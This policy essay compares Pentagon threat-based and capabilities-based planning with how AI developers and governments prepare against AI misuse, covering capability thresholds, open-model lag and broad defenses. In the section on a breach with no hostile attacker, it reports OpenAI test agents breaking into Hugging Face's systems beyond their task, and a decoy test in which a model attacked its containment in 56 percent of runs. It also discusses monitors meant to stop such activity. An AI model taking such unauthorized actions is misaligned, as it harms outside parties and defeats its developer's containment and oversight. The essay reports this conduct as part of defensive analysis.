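CSIS's 2017 essay *Bad Idea* called the argument over threat-based and capabilities-based planning "a largely false debate". It said critics had wrongly described capabilities-based planning as ignoring threats, while admirers of threat-based planning used that term for any planning that considered threats. According to the essay, the two methods differ in how many threats planners examine. Threat-based planning had meant preparing for two particular invasions, which "no one today" was proposing to do again.

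The essay argued that Davis was right about the 1990s. The United States had since fought insurgencies and tried to deter nuclear powers, neither of which resembled the standard scenarios. It had also invaded Iraq, which had not invaded its neighbors again. Even a planner who is fairly sure who the enemy will be can be wrong about its tactics, particularly since an enemy will adapt to American preparations.

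CSIS thought the useful question was how to divide money between gaps that the Pentagon could already demonstrate and needs it might find by considering a wider range of scenarios. For example, if Chinese missiles can already reach an American air base, protecting that base fills a known gap. Preparing to operate after losing a satellite network that nobody has yet attacked meets a possible need. Both could matter in a war with China, so an official who plans for that war still has to decide how much to spend on each.

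This describes the problem better than a choice between two schools does, but the essay offered no rule for dividing the money. It also underestimated how much the labels had mattered. Officials had avoided scenarios about particular countries partly because of what they thought capabilities-based planning required. The essay itself blamed an "extraordinarily poor description" in the 2001 review and concluded that nobody could rescue the term.

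### What the 2001 review foresaw

The review was better at anticipating problems than at explaining its reasoning. Its six goals match many of the problems the Pentagon described in 2012 and 2018, after it began naming China.

| Goal in 2001 | What happened later | Progress by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the homeland, forces and allies from missiles and weapons of mass destruction | North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 2017 | The United States had interceptors in place, with a mixed test record |
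| Keep information systems working under attack | By 2012, states and other groups were able to attack American networks | The Pentagon still saw "significant vulnerabilities" |
| Reach distant regions and sustain forces there | China built missiles that could strike Okinawa | The Pentagon no longer assumed it could assemble forces where it wanted |
| Deny enemies a safe refuge | Al-Qaeda operated from Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere | American forces had killed or captured many of its leaders |
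| Protect space systems | By 2012, satellites faced threats that could disrupt or destroy them | The Pentagon considered space contested |
| Connect the services and give commanders a common picture | The need continued | The services' systems still did not all work together |

The 2001 review's forecast about distant bases was especially good. The 2012 guidance listed nearly the same anti-access weapons, but added electronic and cyber warfare and linked these methods to China and Iran. The 2001 review had described much of the problem but had not named the country that would pose it most severely.

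The United States recognized the problem early but still did not protect itself well enough. Eleven years after the review, the Pentagon was still developing the bomber it wanted for such a war. In 2018 it said that it was emerging from "strategic atrophy" and that its military advantage had been eroding. A defense can fall behind despite hard work because the opponent is improving too, and American forces would probably have been more vulnerable without the early warning. But the 2001 goals had no quantities or deadlines, so nobody could tell in 2008, for example, whether the work was late.

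The Pentagon seems to have made the most visible progress on finding and striking enemies in their refuges, a goal it had written down years earlier. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made officials act on it, because commanders needed drones, surveillance and precise strikes immediately and pressed for them. Nobody was firing missiles at Okinawa or destroying American satellites, so the goals of protecting bases and satellites had to compete for money with wars already under way.

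The six goals also omitted the ability to manufacture weapons in large numbers during a long war. After the United States began supplying Ukraine, munitions shortages and strained factories made this a major concern, and in 2026 the Pentagon made reviving the defense industry one of its four priorities. A planner could have noticed this need in 2001 without knowing who the enemy would be, since any long war uses up weapons.

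### The end of JCIDS

The Pentagon kept JCIDS, its process for approving requirements, long after it had resumed planning against named adversaries. On August 20, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to end the process within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* noted that the change returned control of requirements to the services after 22 years.

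The department's leaders wanted to identify the military's most important needs faster, involve companies earlier and connect requirements to money, according to a version of the order dated November 7, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). (The Trump administration had renamed the Department of Defense, though its legal name had not changed.) Writing in Breaking Defense (2025), a critic who had co-written a study of JCIDS considered the lack of connection to money the most damaging problem, because the process had "divorced needs from resources". GAO had found much the same problem in 2008.

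The replacement works as follows:

1. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council stops approving most requirements. Each year, it instead ranks the "Key Operational Problems" facing the whole military, based on the National Defense Strategy and other guidance.
2. A new engineering office studies the leading problems, invites companies to propose solutions, and tests equipment from different services together.
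3. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, selects problems from the top of the list and recommends what to start, change or cancel.
4. The Pentagon holds back part of its budget each year, beginning with fiscal 2027, to pay for the solutions the board recommends.

The order does not list problems. *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), from the law firm website Inside Government Contracts, suggests missile defense, drone swarms and contested logistics as examples. Contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the ships, aircraft and bases they depend on. Two of the three examples closely resemble goals from 2001.

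When the Pentagon replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), it adopted several of the main ideas behind capabilities-based planning. The new procedure is closer to what Davis recommended than JCIDS was, because officials start from a few difficult missions and choose among solutions within a budget.

Whether this works will depend heavily on the size of the reserve fund, which the order does not fix. If the fund is small, the services could keep buying what they already prefer while the board works on a few extra projects. The Aldridge study's reforms ran into the same difficulty after 2003. But the deputy secretary co-chairs the new board, and its joint decisions go straight into the budget unless he directs otherwise.

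The services' new freedom could speed up ordinary purchases. When the Joint Staff still has to rule on a requirement, it now has 15 days and one round of comments, whereas initial proposals under JCIDS took more than ten months on average. But the services' control over requirements also helped cause the long delay in buying mine-resistant trucks for Iraq. The order keeps a separate route for urgent needs and requires officials to simplify it, which matters more for such cases than the new annual ranking.

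### One pacing scenario

The second Trump administration published its National Defense Strategy on January 23, 2026. It put defending the homeland first and deterring China second, followed by getting allies to do more and rebuilding the defense industry. The administration wanted a "strong denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the islands off China's coast from Japan to the Philippines and beyond. It also said it did not intend to dominate or humiliate China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere*.

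The public document does not mention Taiwan, but CSIS cites a report that classified interim guidance from March 2025 called China the Pentagon's "sole pacing threat" and made preventing a sudden seizure of Taiwan, while defending the American homeland, the "sole pacing scenario". The 2017 essay had said that nobody wanted to plan around two specific threats any longer, but eight years later the Pentagon was reportedly using a single war as its planning standard.

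Planning against China resembles the earlier use of the Soviet Union as a bounding threat, but China is not a close substitute. The Soviet Union's global reach led planners to build a versatile force. A war over Taiwan would depend mainly on ships, aircraft, missiles, satellites and networks, so planning for it is a poorer guide to how many soldiers the United States needs elsewhere than planning for a Soviet war was.

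Recent strategists have been more open about this than planners were in the 1990s. Colby accepted that other dangers would get less attention. CSIS's *Force Structure in the National Defense Strategy* similarly concluded that the 2022 strategy's tight focus on China and Russia meant smaller forces and less involvement in some regions.

The 2026 strategy assigns a possible second war to allies. If the United States were fighting China, for example, European members of NATO would have the main responsibility for stopping Russia. McBrien (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, describes the strategy's discussion of the "simultaneity problem", the danger that several opponents might act at once. Allies may not be ready in time, however. A commission that Congress set up to review the 2022 strategy had already concluded that planning for slightly more than one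 war did not adequately account for simultaneous conflicts.

The Pentagon has therefore reversed the 2001 policy's standard for its forces, and again asks whether they could defeat a named enemy, often in a named place. The 2001 policy also called for testing those forces against many different wars, and it is less clear how much of that the Pentagon has kept. The 2010 review used several combinations of scenarios, and the 2012 guidance called for forces ready for "the full range of contingencies". Since 2018 the public strategies have been short summaries that leave such details to classified versions. By then, the shared scenarios meant to support this testing were also in poor condition. In 2009 the Air Force Association recommended combining a named adversary with many test cases, but the public evidence that the Pentagon plans against a named adversary is much stronger than the evidence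 that it uses many test cases.

American operations in 2025 showed why the other test cases are still necessary. Earlier strategies had barely mentioned the Caribbean, and the services had been reshaping their forces for a war in the Pacific. Starting that summer, the United States confronted Venezuela and gathered its largest fleet in the Caribbean since the Cuban Missile Crisis. By CSIS's count, the fleet made up about 38 percent of the Navy's strength at sea.

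## What AI defenders prepare against, 2023–2026

The Pentagon could return to planning against named adversaries because China had become an obvious adversary. People preparing for harm from AI have no single opponent to plan around. A criminal, a foreign government or a careless company could misuse the same model. And in July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into a company's systems although no hostile person had sent them.

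Developers therefore rely heavily on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies of this kind in 2023. The approach resembles the 2001 review's, but developers have a large advantage because they can test models they have already built. Rumsfeld's planners had to forecast the weapons of unknown enemies decades ahead. Developers still need specific scenarios, because to design a test they have to imagine how someone would use the ability to cause harm.

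### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

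An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Neither condition depends on who would use the exploit or whose systems they would attack.

At that time, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It had first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, only in February.

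Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

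These results are impressive, but each comes from a specific target and specific tools, much like the point scenarios Davis criticized. The threshold requires success against "many" systems, so OpenAI also had to judge how far its examples would generalize. Its judgment seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in ordinary use.

Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must have stronger safeguards during development and before release, but the threshold doesn't determine how strong. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI decides whether they do. As evidence, it reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker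 would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in eight tries. This exaggerates the risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses separate software to screen requests and monitors high-risk accounts. Still, a refusal rate can't establish whether the protection is sufficient unless someone has first decided how much is enough, a problem the Pentagon also had with its missile interceptors.

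OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue program. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and slow or stop it. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because a defender looking for flaws in a system may make the same request as an attacker.

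### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online guide to Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons and much greater expertise.

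Anthropic describes a type of user but names no country or terrorist group, so CB-1 is a little like the generic wars that Colin Powell suggested in 1990. Some description of the user is necessary because advice that a trained virologist would find useless might be exactly what a beginner needs.

The tests are more specific. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers long virology tasks, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and trials of whether the model helped people with acquiring a biological weapon. Each test is based on an assumed route to the weapon, so a route that nobody thought of would go untested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the level at which its policy then required stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

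In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold has changed, and its boundary may have moved too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer one, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for the world's leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, presents the change as a clarification.

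The difference could matter, because helping a team of experts is easier than replacing the best of them. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone applying the older wording might have concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to make the wording more precise, since nobody can test a model against a vague threshold. But a developer that writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides the result is in much the same position as the Missile Defense Agency, which set the goals that GAO later checked.

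### A breach with no hostile attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although OpenAI had not given them this task.

A defender who planned only against hostile states and criminal gangs would not have listed a developer's own test as a threat. OpenAI's Critical threshold didn't cover the danger either. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, wasn't involved, so the agents that carried out the breach ran on models without that designation. Thresholds measure what a model can do, but the breach also depended on what the agents tried to do and how well OpenAI had contained them.

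Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had guarded against harm to outsiders from its customers better than from its own experiments. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company had already paused some of its training for two weeks. It now plans for severe harm both from hostile people using a model and from a model taking unauthorized actions. The second can happen inside the company before any customer has access.

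OpenAI also built a test based on the breach. Its staff added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the test is based on one past incident, and the next may look different. The test could also miss rare attempts. If a model made none in 100 runs, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which would matter to a company running thousands of agents.

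OpenAI also uses software that checks a model's reasoning and actions and stops what appears to be unauthorized activity. Such a monitor can work even if nobody knows in advance why an agent might misbehave, but it still has to recognize the misbehavior. Anthropic has had incidents too. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

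### The argument for adapting society

All these measures work on the model or on access to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that such measures would become less effective over time. It urged governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent.

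Part of their case is the falling cost of training. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3's training used. If governments kept regulating every model above a fixed level of ability, they would eventually have to supervise small firms and perhaps individuals.

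Safeguards can also fail. Some developers release models without them, and people who have a copy of a model can often remove them cheaply. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. Even safeguards that work can block good uses, such as students and scientists learning about viruses.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Safeguards on models act before the first two stages, and adaptation before the other three. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up passwords. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which the paper calls avoidance. It can train employees to recognize such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files, which is defense. It can also keep false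 documents on its servers to mislead whoever steals them, which is a remedy.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay by one of the paper's contributors, compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving. But deaths had risen for much of the century before then, so the comparison is also a reason not to rely on adaptation alone. The essay concedes that AI is spreading unusually fast and into more parts of life.

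The paper's closest analogy is climate policy, in which countries both cut emissions and build flood defenses. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues also borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an attack harder to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which makes the attacker expect to suffer for it. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for denial, because security barriers can stop an AI agent as well as a person, while the threat of prison can influence an agent only through the people who run it.

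The paper does not rank the dangers or the measures against them. Its examples, which include election manipulation and attacks on power or water systems, are meant to help readers think of possible responses. The framework gives a government no way to decide how much of its budget to spend on each.

### Defenses for known and unknown threats

Some defenses outside the model are threat-specific, designed against one identified attacker, weapon or method. Others are threat-agnostic and should work against many attacks, including ones nobody has identified.

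| Defense | Type | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking identified hacking groups | Specific | Attackers reuse tools and methods | New groups, or an AI agent that nobody sent |
| Screening DNA orders against lists of dangerous sequences | Specific | A dangerous order resembles something on the list, and suppliers check | Unfamiliar sequences, or suppliers that don't check |
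| Faster software repair | Agnostic | Someone maintains the software, and users install the fix | Abandoned software, or attacks that trick people instead of machines |
| Recoverable backups | Agnostic | The victim can restore systems before the damage becomes severe | Stolen secrets, or backups that the intruder has also damaged |
| Cleaner indoor air | Agnostic | The disease spreads through shared indoor air | Diseases spread by food, touch or insects |
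| Detection of unfamiliar pathogens | Agnostic | Traces of the outbreak reach a place where someone is testing | Outbreaks elsewhere, or warnings that nobody can act on |

Threat-specific defenses are often precise. An investigator who knows how a hacking group works can warn its likely victims, and a company that makes DNA to order can clear most customers quickly with a good screening list. But the list has to be up to date. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could help someone evade DNA screening because AI might make such lists less reliable.

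Threat-agnostic defenses still depend on assumptions about the attack. Clean air protects people from many airborne diseases, whether natural or engineered, but not from contaminated water. Similarly, Davis's model of halting an invasion applied only to armored armies in a desert.

Each type of defense can also help when the other fails. If a dangerous DNA order gets past the list, monitoring may still detect the resulting disease, and clean air may slow its spread. If an intruder steals secrets, a backup won't help, but knowing that intruder's habits may help the victim find out what was taken.

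Developers have put a dangerous ability to defensive use most directly in software repair. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, and it set up Daybreak Blue so that defenders could use the model to look for more. This helps only if maintainers can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. Otherwise, known flaws will pile up unrepaired, and attackers will have more time to find them.

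### The Pentagon's search for broad-spectrum drugs

The Pentagon has tried to build threat-agnostic defenses against disease. In its 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon decided to spend $1.5 billion over five years on drugs that would each work against many pathogens, including genetically engineered ones. *Transformational Medical Technologies Initiative*, the program's 2007 report to Congress, criticized the usual approach as "one bug: one drug". The new drugs would instead attack something that many pathogens have in common, or strengthen the patient's immune response.

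Unlike the six goals of 2001, this program's goals had quantities and a deadline. Within five years it was supposed to:

- develop at least two technologies for identifying unknown pathogens and quickly making countermeasures;
- determine the genetic sequences of all the relevant threat agents;
- apply to begin human trials of at least two broad-spectrum products, one against viruses, especially those like Ebola that cause hemorrhagic fever, and one against microbes that live inside human cells.

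Funding was to rise from $74 million in fiscal 2006 to $301 million in fiscal 2009. The total over those four years was $747 million, about half of the promised amount.

In September 2011, Check Hayden reported in *Pentagon Retreats from Biological Attacks Protection Initiative* that the Pentagon was dismantling the program. Three of its drugs had reached human trials, but each targeted a single pathogen, and all three came from AVI BioPharma, a small company that had never had a drug approved. None of the program's antibiotics had reached human trials. Large companies saw little profit in rare diseases, and regulators were used to judging a drug against one disease at a time.

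The program did better at making specific drugs quickly. AVI used short pieces of genetic material that attach to a pathogen's genes and block them, so its scientists could start on a new drug once they knew the genetic sequence. As swine flu spread in May 2009, the Pentagon gave AVI a contract, and within months the company had made a drug and tested it in ferrets. Critics objected that other agencies were already spending heavily on influenza and that this type of drug had a poor record. A drug that works in ferrets may fail in people. But the episode is some evidence that a general method can produce a specific defense soon after a new threat appears.

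The two leading Ebola drugs were specific too. According to BioCentury's *Sarepta Therapeutics, Tekmira, U.S. Department of Defense infectious, drug delivery news*, the government chose Tekmira's drug, designed against one species of the virus, and ended its contract for the drug from AVI, by then called Sarepta, for lack of money. Work on Sarepta's drug against the related Marburg virus continued, and a company official quoted by USAMRIID (2015), the Army's infectious disease institute, reported no significant safety concerns. Researchers couldn't ethically infect volunteers and natural outbreaks were too hard to study, so they had to judge the drug's effectiveness from animal tests, which aren't possible for a disease that doesn't exist yet.

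The original plan also had too little money for what it promised. Pentagon officials told GAO that developing a new drug or vaccine against a biological threat cost an average of $1.2 billion, counting failures. GAO's *Biological Defense* (2014) adds that the work can take about 12 years. At that price, $1.5 billion would have paid for about one finished drug or vaccine. The program's five-year goal was only to apply for human trials, but the later, more expensive stages would still have needed funding.

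Some of the money for medical work came from other threat-agnostic defenses. Army officials told GAO that in 2010 the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program took funding from protective equipment to pay for a medical initiative. The changes affected 24 programs and about $1.2 billion over four years. The Air Force lost nearly all the funding, about $50 million, for a threat-detection sensor program. A gas mask can protect a soldier from many agents even if no one has identified them, so planners were partly giving up a general defense that already worked to fund one that was unproven. Officials replied that the services had enough equipment for short-term needs.

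### Giving up the list

Drug developers still needed to know what to work on, so the Pentagon kept a list of biological threats. GAO found that the list contained 20 agents in 2000, 16 in 2001 and 19 in 2012. Two of the agents dropped in 2001 had returned by 2012. A directive required officials to update the list every year, but some of them thought the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review had made the directive obsolete by favoring capabilities over specific threats. GAO disagreed and warned that without regular updates the Pentagon couldn't be sure it was spending money on the most serious dangers. By 2014, 13 of the Pentagon's 43 candidate products used broad-spectrum technologies, and its four approved products covered two of the 19 listed threats.

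COVID-19, which was on no threat list, led the Pentagon to try again. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program's *Approach for Research, Development, and Acquisition of Medical Countermeasure and Test Products* (2022) announced that the program would "pivot away" from a defined list of agents. It called for broad products, such as drugs that strengthen the immune system, to keep troops working while nobody knows what is making them ill. Tests would look for the body's reaction instead of a particular microbe. Once scientists identified the cause, they would quickly develop a specific drug or vaccine.

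This is a more modest aim than the one in 2006, because the broad products mainly have to buy time. It also fits the earlier program's experience with swine flu. The Pentagon still plans to study particular agents, since making a drug for a specific agent requires knowledge of that agent. DefenceTalk's 2023 announcement, *DOD Aims to Shield Warfighters from Novel Biological Agents*, described the "one bug, one drug" approach as no longer viable, sixteen years after the Pentagon had made the same complaint to Congress. The Department of Defense's 2023 briefing slides, *ODASD(CBD) Medical RDA Portfolio Overview*, put medical work at 37 percent of the program's research budget for fiscal 2024–2028.

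Civilian agencies are moving in the same direction. In July 2026 ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, estimated that about 65 percent of the government's five-year need for medical countermeasures was for multi-threat or threat-agnostic products and emerging infectious diseases. That category is broader than threat-agnostic defense because it can include drugs made for a single emerging disease. The largest investment in any single threat was for pandemic influenza. The 65 percent is also a share of estimated need, which may differ from what Congress funds.

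## Which military lessons carry over to AI defense

Donald Rumsfeld's premise was that planners can forecast how enemies will fight without knowing who they are. This is more plausible for AI than it was for the Pentagon, because dangerous AI abilities usually exist on a developer's computers for a few months before most attackers can get them.

### Forecasting the attack without the attacker

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through a service the company controls. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. If these open models lag behind the closed ones by a fairly steady amount of time, a test of today's best closed model is also a forecast of what almost anyone will soon be able to do.

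Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measured in May 2026 how far the best open models trailed the leading models. For each day since the start of the year, its analysts found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This method favored the open models, because they counted as having caught up if they beat the older model in as few as 5 percent of statistical re-runs of the scores. When the analysts required the open model to have a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

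They also think the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the real gap is almost twice what the public tests suggest.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that the best open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, agreed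 that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

These estimates differ, but they all imply that defenders can study an AI capability before attackers have it. Pentagon planners in 2001 had no way to examine an unknown enemy's missile half a year before the enemy got it.

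Low prices also make it less important to know who the attacker is. One long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Robert Gates wanted planners to consider the limits on a real enemy's money and engineers when deciding when to stop buying. Those limits matter little at these prices, although an attacker still needs a target and a reason.

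The first objection to the premise is that AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a model that succeeded in these tests might fail against an alert company. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Defenders can measure what existing models do, but to plan beyond the few months before open models catch up, they have to extrapolate, as Rumsfeld's planners did.

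Knowing what an AI model can do also doesn't reveal an attacker's purpose. A criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service could use the same model to find the same flaw in a hospital's software. The gang would probably lock the hospital's records and demand money, while the intelligence service might quietly copy them for a year. Good backups would help against the gang but do almost nothing about the spying. USNI News carried the complaint that the 2001 review offered "a false clarity" by no longer identifying adversaries, and that complaint applies to AI defense too.

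Some dangers also have no adversary. When a developer's own agents cause the harm, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the open-model lag provides no warning.

The premise therefore holds best for deliberate misuse, and for about six months ahead. This claim is much narrower than the Pentagon's, which covered decades, but it has better evidence.

### A defense that takes two years

Half a year of warning helps only defenders who can act in that time. Suppose a defense takes 24 months to build, and work starts on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. Open models would have the same ability after four to seven months, so the defense would be ready 17 to 20 months too late. A defense that takes three months to build would be ready one to four months before open models had the ability.

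The owner of a defense that is quick to build can wait to see what the new model does and design against that. When a defense takes longer, work has to start before the ability exists, so a broad design is safer. Build time is a better reason to choose broad defenses than a general belief in flexibility, because it shows which defenses need to be broad.

Planners can estimate how far ahead the slow defense has to look by using figures from METR, a research organization that tests how well AI models work on their own. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster since 2024.

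If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every *d* months, it is 16 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months. The table compares the seven-month doubling time with an assumed shorter one of four months.

| Months to build the defense | Horizon if it doubles every seven months | Horizon if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29 hours | 45 hours |
| 12 | 53 hours | 128 hours |
| 24 | 172 hours | 1,024 hours |

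At 40 hours a week, 172 hours is about a month of one person's work, and 1,024 hours is about half a year. The results from the two rates differ by a factor of six after 24 months, but only by a factor of about 1.6 after six months. The faster a defense can be built, therefore, the less it depends on which rate is right.

These figures extrapolate a disputed trend beyond the range that can be measured reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and every figure in the table is above that limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or longer. METR sees no sign of the growth slowing. But a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential at first, and METR notes that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates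 of where it would level off.

The starting point may be wrong too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the timing of tasks could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 percent. A reduction of 30 percent would delay each figure in the table by about two months at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one. Over two years, that delay matters much less than the choice between the two rates.

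A time horizon also leaves out much of what a defender needs to know. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear definition of success, and models do worse on messier work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer than for software, so the software trend is a poor basis for predicting when models will become dangerous in, say, biology. Even within software, a defender can't infer from an average whether a model could carry out a particular attack. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

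Still, the arithmetic is good enough to show that someone who can't tell whether attackers' tools will handle a month's work or half a year's work in 2028 should not base a two-year design on either number. Building in stages is a sensible response, provided that each stage has to pass its tests before anyone buys the next, which the Pentagon did not require for its missile interceptors.

### Many scenarios as tests

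Paul Davis wanted planners to test their forces against many different wars instead of designing them for one. AI defenders have at least as much reason to plan for many cases, because models' scores vary so much from test to test. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known security flaws. It beat two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop working attacks. Epoch's combined index put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. An official who looked only at CyberGym would have concluded that defenders had no warning time left.

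If one test becomes the requirement, people also start preparing for that test. Epoch suspects that developers of open models prepare for public tests more than other developers do, which would explain why their models do worse on private ones. The American military services did something similar with the two standard war scenarios used for planning in the 1990s.

A hospital can apply the lesson without any software. It might start by asking whether it could recover if criminals encrypted its records on an ordinary weekday, then change the details. The attack might come at night, or the intruders might have damaged the backups a month earlier. The flaw they used might have no fix, or the intruder might be an AI agent that demands no ransom. Perhaps the most useful change would be to suppose that twenty hospitals are attacked in the same week, since they may all rely on the same few recovery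 specialists.

The main objection is cost. Experts built AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. When a model gets stuck partway, AISI can't always tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for that step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats their results as weaker evidence than results from its larger set of short tasks. Few hospitals or city governments could build even one. The Pentagon had far more money, but its shared scenarios still became so detailed that senior officials stopped using them.

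That is a good argument for rough scenarios, but a much weaker argument for returning to a single detailed scenario. Twenty hospital managers could work through the cases above in an afternoon, but they would still miss any danger that none of them had thought of.

### Knowing when to stop

The Pentagon never settled how well its missile interceptors had to perform, so nobody could say when it had bought enough. Many AI defenses could avoid this problem because their performance is easy to measure. A hospital can count the hours it takes to restore its records, and a software company can count the days between publishing a security fix and getting it onto users' computers.

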